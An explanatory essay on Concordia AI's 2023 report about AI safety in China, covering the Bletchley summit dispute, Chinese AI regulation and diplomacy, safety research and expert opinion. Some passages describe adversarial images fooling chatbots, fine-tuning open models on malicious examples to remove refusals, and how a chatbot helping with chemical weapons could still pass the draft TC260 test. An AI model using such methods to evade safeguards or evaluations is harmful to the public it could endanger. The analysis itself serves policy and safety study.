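# Concordia AI's 2023 report "State of AI Safety in China"

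## Why Concordia AI wrote the report in 2023

*State of AI Safety in China* is an English-language survey of how China was dealing with the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, released it on 23 October 2023, according to issue 4 of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Nine days later, the British government opened the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The report is more than 150 pages long and has six sections, which cover domestic governance, international governance, technical research on AI safety, the views of Chinese experts, self-regulation by Chinese AI developers, and public opinion. It was the first in a series, and Concordia announced the latest edition in its newsletter in July 2026.

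Concordia AI (安远AI in Chinese) describes itself as a social enterprise, a business with a public purpose. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he moved into AI safety, according to his contributor biography for a Singapore conference on AI (SCAI, *Brian Tse*, 2023). He was also a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute. Concordia advises on policy, supports safety researchers in China and promotes exchanges with other countries. In June 2023 it co-hosted a full-day forum on AI safety at the conference of the Beijing Academy of AI, a government-backed laboratory. Speakers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Chinese universities, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used his speech to call for cooperation with China. Concordia described the forum in *AI Safety in China #1*,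 the first issue of its newsletter, which covered May to August 2023. Like the newsletter, the report grew out of Concordia's work following Chinese developments for foreign readers. Kwan Yee Ng, a programme manager at Concordia, presented the report in public with Tse, and the two wrote the next edition with their colleague Jason Zhou (Zhou, Ng and Tse, *The State of AI Safety in China*, 2024).

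### The dispute over China's invitation

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023 during a visit to the United States. People disagreed from the start about whether China should attend. On 8 June senior MPs in Sunak's Conservative Party urged him to invite China (Devlin 2023, *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory MPs tell Rishi Sunak*). In August The National (2023) reported similar advice from Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. Tegmark argued that China was limiting what AI could do while the West did nothing, and that Britain and its allies should work with China instead of competing.

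*What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, sets out the reasoning from a small expert workshop that GovAI held on the summit's aims. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China into productive talks, because the OECD and the G7 exclude China by default and the United Nations struggles to make progress. They also thought global AI governance would probably fail without China, because irresponsible Chinese development could threaten every other country and export controls on advanced chips would probably only delay it. In their view, China would be more likely to accept rules it had helped write, and its own AI policy was still open to influence. One participant disagreed, arguing that a Chinese delegation could make the summit less productive. Other governments might lose enthusiasm, and attendees might not discuss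 some subjects freely with Chinese officials in the room.

The case for inviting China to the summit depended on enough people there taking AI safety seriously for the summit to build on. Garfinkel and Heim briefly supported this premise by noting that prominent Chinese academics had signed a statement on AI risk and that Chinese actors had signalled interest in global governance. Concordia's report presented the evidence at length.

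The British government had already decided to invite China to its AI safety summit when the report appeared. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, confirmed the invitation in September, HuffPost UK reported, arguing that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had said that China should stay out because it was a threat and not part of the "free world". The minister Paul Scully (2023) repeated Cleverly's reason in *China: National Security*, a written answer to Parliament of 17 October, and called the invitation a matter of national interest.

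Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw China's invitation to the AI summit in the week before it began, the same week the report was released. In a letter quoted in HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*, she wrote that Beijing had a "fundamentally different attitude" to AI and saw it as a means of state control. She added that no reasonable person could expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a meeting, given its attitude to international law. According to The Independent, she also thought that the concerns that led Britain to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network should have guided the choice of guests. Sunak replied in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) on 26 October. He acknowledged that some people wanted China excluded, but said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without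 at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) pointed out that Sunak's position was awkward for a government that had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". But it also gave reasons for the invitation: China was among the leaders in AI capability and had already written detailed AI rules, and Britain could hardly claim a leading role in global governance without China. On 30 October, Chatham House still considered China's attendance uncertain, partly because the United States had just tightened its export controls on AI chips.

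Ng told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, in spring 2024 that after the launch of ChatGPT some influential voices had presented AI as a zero-sum contest between China and certain Western countries, and had argued that China did not care about the risks or was unlikely to act on them. Concordia therefore set out to establish how much China did care and whether it would take meaningful measures. Laws, research papers and speeches are good evidence of how much China cares and partial evidence of whether it will act, but they have little bearing on Truss's prediction that Beijing would break its word. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised a related doubt that is also compatible with every fact in Concordia's survey. He told Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that taking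 part in discussions of AI safety might benefit Beijing in other ways, if only by buying time for China's own AI development.

Tse said Concordia wrote the report because of an "information asymmetry". Chinese specialists, he told the Carnegie Council, followed the European Union's AI Act and OpenAI's safety work every day, while their foreign counterparts often knew very little about comparable work in China. Concordia knew of no earlier attempt to map the whole field for an international audience, so it wrote the report mainly in English and released only an article in Chinese. Tse thought the gap was especially serious in the summer of 2023, when British officials and experts were debating the guest list for the summit at Bletchley Park. Concordia believed that the summit should include China and, he said, "made a public case for this". It hoped above all for a shared statement on the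 risks of the most advanced models, which the summit produced. The report came too late to affect China's invitation, but Tse handed it to other people at the summit.

### Frontier AI, safety and *anquan*

"Frontier AI" was a fairly new term in 2023, and people used it in different ways. The Science Media Centre published one expert's reaction to Sunak's speech. The expert understood the British government to be using the term for single systems that can do many different tasks, and objected that this left out the more specialised systems already on sale, even though most of the same risks applied to them.

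Concordia's definition of frontier AI includes some specialised systems. The 2024 edition explains the definition most clearly, with a chart by Zhou, Ng and Tse that plots generality against potential harm. Frontier AI covers the most capable general-purpose models, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 at the lower end of the range, and narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering. It excludes older general models such as GPT-3 and narrow systems that Concordia considered low-risk, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Ng described the 2023 report's focus in much the same terms. She listed large-scale disinformation, cyberattacks, the misuse of synthetic biology and, further off, autonomous systems that escape human control. She also thought unemployment caused by AI was very important, but it was not the report's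 subject.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security". Zhou, Ng and Tse define AI safety as protecting people from broad harm by an AI system, whether through accident or misuse. AI security means protecting the system itself against attack or compromise, for instance by preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The report therefore uses "AI safety/security" where a Chinese text doesn't make clear which is meant, and Jeffrey Ding's translation newsletter ChinAI uses the same term.

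In official documents *anquan* often also means the control of content, which makes it harder to translate. In October 2023 a Chinese standards committee known as TC260 published draft requirements for the *anquan* of generative AI services, which providers would have to meet in order to register with the authorities. Neither "basic safety requirements" nor "basic security requirements", the version Concordia AI used in its newsletter, conveys what the draft was mostly about. An English reader may expect the first to cover tests for help with weapons or for loss of human control, and the second suggests defences against hackers. The draft listed 31 risks in five categories, among them content that violates "socialist core values", discriminatory content and breaches of commercial rules. Providers would have to check 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% acceptable, then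 put 1,000 test questions to the model with a pass rate of at least 90%.

The ambiguity matters to the British dispute because reading every mention of *anquan* as AI safety in the Bletchley sense makes the Chinese government look deeply worried about frontier risks, while reading it as censorship supports Truss's view that Beijing sees AI as a tool of state control. Concordia told its subscribers that the TC260 draft standard did not address frontier safety, but that officials could later use the same testing methods for that purpose.

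The report's focus on frontier risks excluded several subjects. Ng told the Carnegie Council that military applications lay somewhat outside Concordia's expertise, though the report did consider civilian models that people could also misuse. The 2024 edition explicitly excludes lethal autonomous weapons, data security and the physical protection of AI facilities. It keeps two subjects on the border between safety and security: the use of AI to mount cyberattacks or develop biological and chemical weapons, and how well models resist manipulation. State surveillance also falls outside the definition of frontier risk. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher whom Henshall interviewed, called China a leading player in that technology, and Truss's letter had accused Beijing of using technology to oppress millions of people. The report therefore addressed a narrower question than the one that divided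 British politicians.

### Method and independence

Concordia worked mainly from published Chinese material. Ng mentioned documents, speeches and surveys, which the team searched for material on frontier risks. The technical section drew on papers by Chinese laboratories. Tse said Concordia also consulted experts and supporters in China to make sure the account was complete and matched their understanding. The team had expected to write about 50 pages. The final length surprised Tse more than the contents did, because Concordia was already working in the field.

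This method is good for finding Chinese work on AI safety but weaker for measuring its share of Chinese AI research, since even a long list of such work doesn't show how much other research there is. Concordia tightened one part of the method for the 2024 edition, in which Zhou, Ng and Tse counted a research group as key only if it had a senior author on at least three frontier safety papers over about a year. Five groups from the October 2023 list then dropped out for lack of relevant publications, so the first list had been generous. Consulting Chinese experts would have caught errors and omissions, but people who work in a field may be slow to notice that a description of it is too favourable.

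Concordia AI said in 2023 that it was independent and not affiliated with or funded by any government or political group. In the 2024 edition, it also disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, which it said were unrelated to the writing of that edition. It did not name the companies or any donors. Tse had also advised some of the world's leading AI firms, according to the Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse*.

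Concordia's closeness to its subject probably matters more than its income. The executive summary cites the 2023 conference of the Beijing Academy of AI as a sign that Chinese experts were discussing frontier risks in depth, and Concordia had co-hosted and moderated the conference's safety forum. Prominent Chinese scientists did speak there, but the forum is weaker evidence of a spontaneous change of mood than an event Concordia had no part in. Tse, Ng and their colleague Yawen Duan also co-wrote a large survey of alignment research (work on making an AI system's aims match what people intend), which came out a week after the report. Their co-authors included Gao Wen and Zhu Songchun, two of the senior scientists whose warnings Concordia relays to foreign readers.

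The same connections gave Concordia knowledge that few foreign analysts had. Its staff could read the sources in Chinese, knew which institutions were influential, and could ask the people involved what a document meant. Most of the evidence is public, so sceptics who read Chinese can check it. Concordia also reported that Chinese laboratories had been largely passive about frontier risks and that data on public opinion were poor. These conclusions did not help the case for cooperation, and an organisation interested only in advocacy would have had reason to play them down.

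Even language skills and good contacts do not fully overcome the limits of relying on public statements. Drexel noted that the Chinese authorities do not generally welcome petitions and demands. When Chinese academics signed a call for tighter regulation of AI in October 2023, he suspected they might have cleared it with officials beforehand. Official approval could mean the government shared their concern or saw some other advantage in letting them speak.

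## What the report found about Chinese regulation and diplomacy

Concordia's central finding on domestic policy was that China had built powerful tools for governing AI and was not using them against frontier risks, but could do so later. Readers can confirm from the published rules that frontier risks were left out. Whether China could later use the tools against those risks is harder to assess, because it depends on how each tool works and who operates it. Tse described the tools to the Carnegie Council as layers ranging from binding regulations to voluntary standards and local trials.

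### The three regulations and the algorithm registry

Until 2020, according to Tse, China's binding rules on AI dealt only with narrow uses such as drones and self-driving cars. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees online content and data, then led three broader regulations between December 2021 and July 2023. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms to the Communist Party's alarm over ByteDance's news apps, in which algorithms chose what people read. Officials later added limits on price discrimination and protections for delivery workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Rules on "deep synthesis" (synthetic text, images, sound and video) came out in November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. They require clear labels on content that could mislead the public.

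The CAC soon decided that the deep synthesis rules did not fit chatbots. In April 2023 it published a draft regulation on generative AI that required both training data and output to be "true and accurate". Chinese companies objected, and no developer could guarantee this because language models can generate false statements. The CAC dropped the requirement from the final measures of 13 July. Concordia AI noted that the CAC took only three months to finalize the draft, compared with nine for the deep synthesis rules. The final text also appeared to exempt research that is not open to the public.

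All three regulations require providers of services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people to file details with the algorithm registry and carry out a security assessment (the Chinese word, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security"). The public sees very little of what companies file. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes the entry for the list of trending topics on Weibo, a social media platform. Weibo's explanation, which an outsider could have guessed, was that the algorithm adds together a topic's popularity in searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

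The CAC receives more information from companies than it publishes. Sheehan and Du worked out from screenshots in the registry's user manual that companies must name every dataset they used for training, declare any use of biometric or personal information, and upload their security self-assessment. They found no sign that companies had to hand over the algorithms or the underlying code.

Sheehan calls the registry "regulatory scaffolding" because, once it exists, a ministry can attach new disclosure requirements to it without building a new institution. He made this point three months before Concordia's report. Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI later said in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that he too thought China could use the registry to regulate artificial general intelligence (AGI).

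Scholars disagree about how much power the registry gives officials. The 2021 rules allowed providers to file up to ten working days after launch, which suggests simple record-keeping, but the practice became stricter for chatbots. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, compares two opposing views. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many firms only had to register their assessments. Sheehan thought regulators were running something closer to a licensing system, because they withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in spring 2024 and largely sided with Sheehan, finding that ordinary registration was mostly a formality but that public-facing chatbots also went through a much harder process in which the authorities tested the model before launch. The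 regulation mentions only filing and assessment, so the power to block a chatbot seems to come more from practice than from the text.

### The draft AI law and the softer layers

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) would write AI licensing into law. The State Council, China's cabinet, had announced in June 2023 that it would prepare a national AI law, and scholars published this unofficial draft in August to influence the discussion. A new National AI Office would keep a "negative list" of AI products and services. Companies would need a permit to develop or offer anything on the list, and only a filing for everything else.

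Applicants for a permit would have to employ experts in human supervision, have technical measures that keep the system safe and controllable, and have emergency plans suited to its risks. The office would have 45 days to decide once it had accepted a complete application, with a possible extension of ten days. A company would have to apply again if technical improvements changed the risks, and it could lose its permit after repeated security incidents.

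Concordia AI saw worry about loss of control in these conditions and in a further duty to ensure that people can intervene at any point while a listed service is running. That is a fair reading of the conditions, but the office would decide which products to list by weighing a system's importance to the economy and society against the harm that could follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it or obtained it illegally. A model that did harm without outside interference fits those criteria poorly. Concordia thought the draft's various risk assessments were probably mostly about cybersecurity, privacy and discrimination, although the drafters' covering statement mentioned the "emergent" properties of models. It also warned that people did not generally regard the academy as a key influence on Chinese AI policy.

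The science and technology ethics review already had official backing. In October 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other departments issued the final procedure, which took effect on 1 December. Institutions that do AI research in ethically sensitive fields must set up a review committee of at least seven members. Some projects also need a review by independent experts, whom local or ministerial authorities appoint, before development begins. Concordia AI listed the kinds of AI on the expert-review list:

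- human-machine systems that strongly affect people's emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health

The entry on autonomous systems could cover a great deal, and Concordia pointed out that the reviews are among the few Chinese requirements that apply while a system is still in development. Early review is valuable for addressing loss of control because a dangerous model might do damage before its public release. But the reviews focus mostly on bias and privacy, according to Tse, and a committee inside the institution proposing the research handles most cases. Concordia's 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, reported that little information had emerged about how companies and institutes were running the reviews.

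Technical standards in China are voluntary at first, but regulators often cite them, and Tse said they can become de facto requirements. Concordia found that existing standards mostly covered security and robustness, meaning a model's resistance to errors and attacks. It also found signs of wider concern. A 2018 white paper by a government standards institute called for regulating and assessing AI systems that might threaten humans. A 2019 white paper by TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, said autonomy might lead algorithms to improve themselves, and China's top AI standards body mentioned alignment in a 2023 document. The two white papers show that such concerns had reached official bodies years before ChatGPT, although white papers don't require anyone to test AI systems.

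Local policies carry the least legal weight. Concordia's report covered two, one from Chengdu and a policy on AGI that Beijing's city government issued in May 2023. Some of the local measures promoted research on aligning AGI with human intentions, and Beijing's called for benchmarks to evaluate the safety of AI systems, according to Sixth Tone. Beijing matters more than other cities because it was home to almost half of China's large language models. Concordia thought its policy might foreshadow national ones, because China has a long tradition of trying measures locally first. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* repeated the argument in November, when Shanghai and Guangdong issued policies of their own. But all of these policies were mainly about speeding up development. A national government that copied them might adopt the support for computing power and data without making the vague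 safety provisions more specific.

### From a chatbot filing to a chemical weapons test

Tse told the Carnegie Council that if regulators began to worry that AI might generate harmful chemical substances, they could "very easily" add the concern to the registry and its security assessments. Ng (2024) made the same argument about biological weapons in *AI Policy in China*. TC260's draft security standard of 11 October 2023, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, is detailed enough to show what adding such a concern would involve.

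Under the draft, a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public could build on another developer's model only if that model was already on file with the authorities. Besides checking 4,000 samples of its training data by hand, the company would use keywords and automatic classifiers to check at least a tenth of all the data, and 98% of that sample would have to pass. It would blacklist any source in which more than 5% of the material was illegal or "unhealthy".

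Next the company would write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks in the standard's appendix. It would put 1,000 of them, chosen at random, to the chatbot, and at least 90% of the answers would have to be acceptable. The chatbot would also have to refuse at least 95% of a set of 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and could refuse no more than 5% of another 300 that it ought to answer. The pool for the second set would include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot could not pass by avoiding politics altogether.

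The company would record a verdict on every provision, attach its evidence, have the responsible managers sign the report and submit it with its filing. Lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise said the company would also open test accounts for the authorities and might have to retrain the model several times before officials were satisfied. Baidu's ERNIE Bot and two other chatbots had registered on 31 August 2023, before the draft existed, so these thresholds cannot have been a condition for the first approvals.

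Adding chemical weapons would be simple in principle and would require no new law or agency. TC260 would add them to the appendix as a 32nd risk, companies would write questions about them, and the results would reach the same officials in the same report.

But the scoring would be almost useless for this purpose. Suppose chemical weapons received the draft's minimum of 20 questions in each set. A random draw of 1,000 from about 2,000 questions would include roughly ten about chemical weapons. A chatbot that failed all ten would lose one percentage point, and the draft allows it to lose ten. The set of questions to refuse needs only 500 entries, so a draw of 300 would include about 12 on chemical weapons, and the 95% threshold permits 15 failures. A chatbot that helped with every chemical weapons question could therefore pass both tests if it did well on nearly everything else. An average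 score is a reasonable way to control offensive or forbidden content, where the amount matters, but a single good answer about weapons may be enough to cause a disaster.

TC260 could fix the arithmetic by setting a separate threshold for weapons, but changing what the test measures would be harder. A refusal rate shows how a model responds to plain requests, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation has to establish how much the model could help someone who disguises the request, breaks it into innocent-looking steps or retrains the model to comply. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the May 2024 version, Bit Wise found that the standard still did not require developers to try to trick their models. Chemists would have to design a dangerous-capability evaluation and judge the results, but the CAC's expertise is in online content. Sheehan and Du mention a report that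 ByteDance staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials.

The registry also applies too late to address some frontier risks. It covers only services offered to the public, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything. The ethics review could fill this gap, but only if there were capability tests for reviewers to request.

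Ng told the Carnegie Council that besides social stability and economic growth, Chinese policy is also motivated by genuine concern about safety, which people often overlook. She cited an April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. The official summary said that China should attach importance to AGI and give priority to preventing its risks. The fate of the "true and accurate" rule suggests that officials would relax a requirement that threatened the industry, although a ban on help with chemical weapons would interfere with far fewer ordinary uses. Ng acknowledged in 2024 that there were still no concrete tests for such risks, even after TC260 had advised developers to pay attention to them.

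Sheehan and Du support Concordia's view with a historical parallel. China's early attempts to control the internet and social media looked clumsy, and many observers thought them futile, but officials learned how the technology worked and gradually increased their control. This is good evidence that Chinese regulators can strengthen a weak instrument, but weaker evidence that they would do so for frontier risks, because the Party regarded control of information as essential and had not yet shown the same determination about those risks.

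### Human control, terrorism and the United Nations

China's diplomacy addresses frontier risks more directly than its regulations do. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, five days before Concordia AI released its report. Concordia AI considered the initiative China's most comprehensive statement on international AI governance so far. Much of it concerns national sovereignty, privacy, discrimination and the equal right of all countries to develop and use AI. It also calls for testing based on a system's level of risk, for developers to keep AI under human control, and for joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals.

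Human control was an established theme before the 2023 initiative. Sheehan lists ethical norms from September 2021, written by an expert committee linked to the science ministry, under which people should keep control of AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. In the same year, Ng said, the foreign ministry argued at the UN that the relevant weapons systems should remain under human control. The initiative extended the principle to civilian AI. According to Concordia AI, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

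This consistency makes it unlikely that China invented the position to win an invitation to Bletchley Park. The government's meaning is less certain. It may fear systems that nobody can control, or object mainly to those the state cannot control, and the phrase could cover both. In his speech, Zhang also accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing others, an obvious reference to the United States.

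Cooperation on preventing terrorists from misusing AI looked easier. Ng said the UN secretary-general and the representatives of Japan, Mozambique and Ghana had raised the same concern at the Security Council meeting. Concordia inferred that China might be willing to share information about how terrorists could use AI. The initiative contains no such offer, and governments would still have to agree on whom they count as terrorists or extremists.

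Concordia concluded that successful cooperation depended on choosing the right forum, because China had clearly said it wanted to discuss AI under the United Nations. The initiative supports talks within the UN framework on a new international institution to govern AI. Chinese officials call their approach "true" multilateralism, which Ng explained as a central role for the UN and more representation for developing countries. Concordia expected China to insist on a strong presence for those countries in any new body. A forum set up by a few rich countries for themselves would not meet this demand, even if its safety proposals were sensible.

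China also had alternatives. The BRICS group, then made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, had announced an AI study group, and Xi had chosen a Chinese-led forum for his initiative. Ng warned that excluding China could lead to parallel efforts that made coordination on safety harder. If rules covered only one bloc, dangerous models in the other would fall outside any common system of tests or warnings.

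Working through the UN, as China preferred, had drawbacks. Participants in GovAI's workshop on the summit had complained that the UN struggled to make progress, and a body that must also settle questions of development and sovereignty will have less time for testing frontier models. China was still willing to take part in some diplomacy outside the UN, since it attended the Bletchley summit, which Britain had organised, and signed its declaration. It may have been more flexible about meetings and joint statements than about a permanent institution, which the initiative specifically proposes to place under the UN.

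## What the report found about research, experts, companies and the public

Concordia's evidence was strongest on research, because anyone can read a paper and judge whether it is about safety. It was weaker on expert opinion and company practice. It was weakest on public opinion, because hardly anyone had asked the Chinese public about frontier AI.

### Thirteen laboratories and four kinds of research

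Concordia counted at least thirteen notable Chinese laboratories that had released preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) on AI safety in the year before October 2023. It thought the research had become more advanced during that year, although the laboratories varied considerably in their focus on safety and the sophistication of their work. Concordia discussed research on specification, robustness, interpretability and evaluation. The report's executive summary names no individual papers, but the newsletter described several from the same months.

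Specification means getting a system to aim at what people actually want. Chinese laboratories mostly worked on variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version, people compare answers from a language model, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answers people prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, since the most helpful reply to a request for a poison recipe is also the most harmful.

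Peking University's PAIR Lab tried to address the conflict between being helpful and avoiding harm with Beaver, an open-source library for "safe RLHF". The method trains a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a set level. Concordia AI reported that the lab's model did better on safety measures than Stanford's Alpaca, but was unsure how promising the approach was. Alpaca was easy to beat because it had no comparable safety training.

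Papers on RLHF are fairly weak evidence of concern about frontier risks. The technique also makes chatbots more pleasant and useful, so a company would want it even if it had never thought about loss of control. RLHF relies on people recognising a good answer, which becomes harder as systems do work that people cannot easily check.

Concordia AI considered Chinese work on robustness internationally notable. In September 2023, a team led by Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University tested whether subtly altered images could fool chatbots that accept pictures. The researchers could not inspect the commercial systems' inner workings, so they designed the images to fool models they could inspect, then tried the same images on the chatbots. Concordia AI reported that the attacks succeeded 22% of the time against Google's Bard, 26% against Bing Chat, 45% against GPT-4V and 86% against ERNIE Bot, made by the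 Chinese company Baidu.

A second paper in the same issue of the newsletter bears more directly on misuse. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara further trained openly released models on 100 malicious examples. After one hour of training on a single graphics processor, the models would produce harmful content but remained helpful for ordinary tasks. Developers cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so this is a serious problem for any safeguard that consists only of training the model to refuse.

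Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Several Chinese researchers had explored it extensively, particularly for computer vision, where systems analyse images. Some of those methods may also help with large language models, but explaining how a network recognises an image leaves most questions about a chatbot unanswered. Concordia's 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, still found relatively little interpretability work on frontier models, partly because researchers often studied smaller ones.

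Chinese researchers had also begun to write safety evaluations for Chinese-language models. In July 2023 a group from Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University released CValues, a benchmark with two parts. The first measures how much harmful or risky content a model's answers contain, and the second measures "responsibility", which the group defined as positive guidance and "humanistic care". The group tested ChatGPT and nine Chinese models, and ChatGPT scored highest on safety. Neither part tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and Concordia found that Chinese evaluations generally did not focus on dangerous capabilities. But by the end of 2024, Concordia had recorded more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests for frontier risks.

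Concordia later built a database of papers using a narrower definition of safety research, which leaves out relevant work on smaller models. It found an average of about six Chinese papers a month on frontier safety between roughly April and October 2023. Even allowing for that exclusion, this is not many for all of China's universities and companies.

### The funding gap

Concordia told Sixth Tone that China had not made any major state investment in AI safety research, either through National Natural Science Foundation grants or through government plans and pilot projects. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology who works on interpretability, said he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he could not raise enough money, especially from industry. He said researchers mostly relied on "self-motivation" and needed to know that safety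 work would not hold back their careers.

The 2024 edition reports that the foundation had already invited proposals in 2022 and 2023 on subjects such as poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. These are all robustness topics, the area where Chinese research was strongest. The foundation's first call for projects on value alignment came only after the 2023 report. It offered a total of 3 million yuan, about $400,000, and two of its six research topics were about safety.

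The lack of funding is better evidence of official priorities than a speech, because a government that badly wanted alignment research could have paid for it. But China is not very different from other countries in this respect. Tse estimated in his interview with the Carnegie Council that less than 5% of worldwide spending on AI research and development went to safety.

### From "AI threat theory" to the open letters

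Some leading Chinese experts voiced worries about advanced AI as early as 2016, but Concordia found that they were exceptions. Ng recalled that some Chinese media mocked these worries as "AI threat theory". The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly traces the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s.

The release of GPT-3 in 2020 led more academics to discuss the subject. In 2021 Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, two scientists on a committee that advised the government on AI strategy, published an article with colleagues about the risks of AGI and possible countermeasures. The article drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which had shaped the Western debate. But interest was still too limited for China's two main AI conferences, the World AI Conference in Shanghai and the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, to hold separate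 sessions on the subject.

Frontier risk became a common topic among Chinese experts in 2023. Chinese experts signed two public statements published that year. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, published in March, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A one-sentence statement published in May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

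One of them was Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He told Shen Qiusha (沈湫莎, 2023) of the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* that he supported the pause because AI companies were all rushing into large models and few talked about how to prevent the risks. He did not think six months would be long enough to deal with those risks, but it would be much better than making no preparations. He considered the threat as important as climate change and possibly more urgent. In July he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction, and that nobody had yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people. His fears did not depend on generative AI being really intelligent, which he doubted in the same speech.

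Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, spoke about the danger of losing control of advanced AI at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing in May. Concordia knew of no earlier case in which the head of a major Chinese technology company had publicly mentioned loss of control. But most of his speech was about the benefits of large models, and he called for international rules partly because China needed a seat at the "cards table" to have influence. Huang was more worried when he spoke at the Beijing Academy of AI's conference in June. He argued that people knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion.

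Concordia's description of these discussions as "more mainstream" is reasonable if it means that prominent people could raise the subject at major events without seeming eccentric, but too strong if it means that most Chinese AI researchers shared the worry. A list of signatories doesn't show how many did, because it leaves out researchers who disagreed or had no opinion.

### What signatures and speeches reveal about policy

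Several of the experts who spoke out were close to the government. Zeng was one of seven members of an expert committee on AI governance at the science ministry. In an article on managing AI risks that appeared around the time of the report, two other members, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi, warned with their co-authors that humanity could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. Officials had therefore almost certainly heard the case for taking frontier risks seriously, but the government could still choose other priorities. After describing Zeng's speech at the UN, Concordia cautioned that the Chinese government's willingness to act on extreme risks remained to be seen.

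The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives good reason to doubt that the warnings were a performance for foreigners. Most of the statements it collects are in Chinese and appeared on local platforms, and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Scientists trying to deceive Western governments would probably have publicised their warnings more widely. This argument is weaker against Drexel's suspicion that scientists had cleared their public appeals with officials, since officials can approve domestic speeches too. The speeches are good evidence that some well-placed scientists were worried and that the authorities let them say so.

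Public statements may also influence policy later, even when they do not reflect it at the time. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that senior Chinese figures, by attending Bletchley and signing the extinction statement, helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though a less important one than economic growth. The gap between experts and leaders did not close quickly. *AI Safety in China #24*, a much later issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, describes an official internet conference where experts still did most of the talking about frontier risks, while the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

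### Bottom-line thinking

Several Chinese experts used the phrase "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) when discussing AI risks. "Bottom line" here means a floor, rather than the usual English sense of a final result or most important point. People who think this way work out the worst that could happen, decide which outcomes they will never accept, and prepare for those outcomes even if they seem unlikely. The phrase is common in Communist Party language and is not specific to AI.

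Concordia compared bottom-line thinking to the precautionary principle in European policymaking, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying action against a serious threat. Both would justify measures against loss of control before anyone has proved that it will happen. But strong versions of the precautionary principle require a developer to show that a product is safe before selling it, while bottom-line thinking lets developers move as fast as they like as long as they stay above the bottom line. Bottom-line thinking is therefore probably easier to reconcile with a government policy of rapid AI development.

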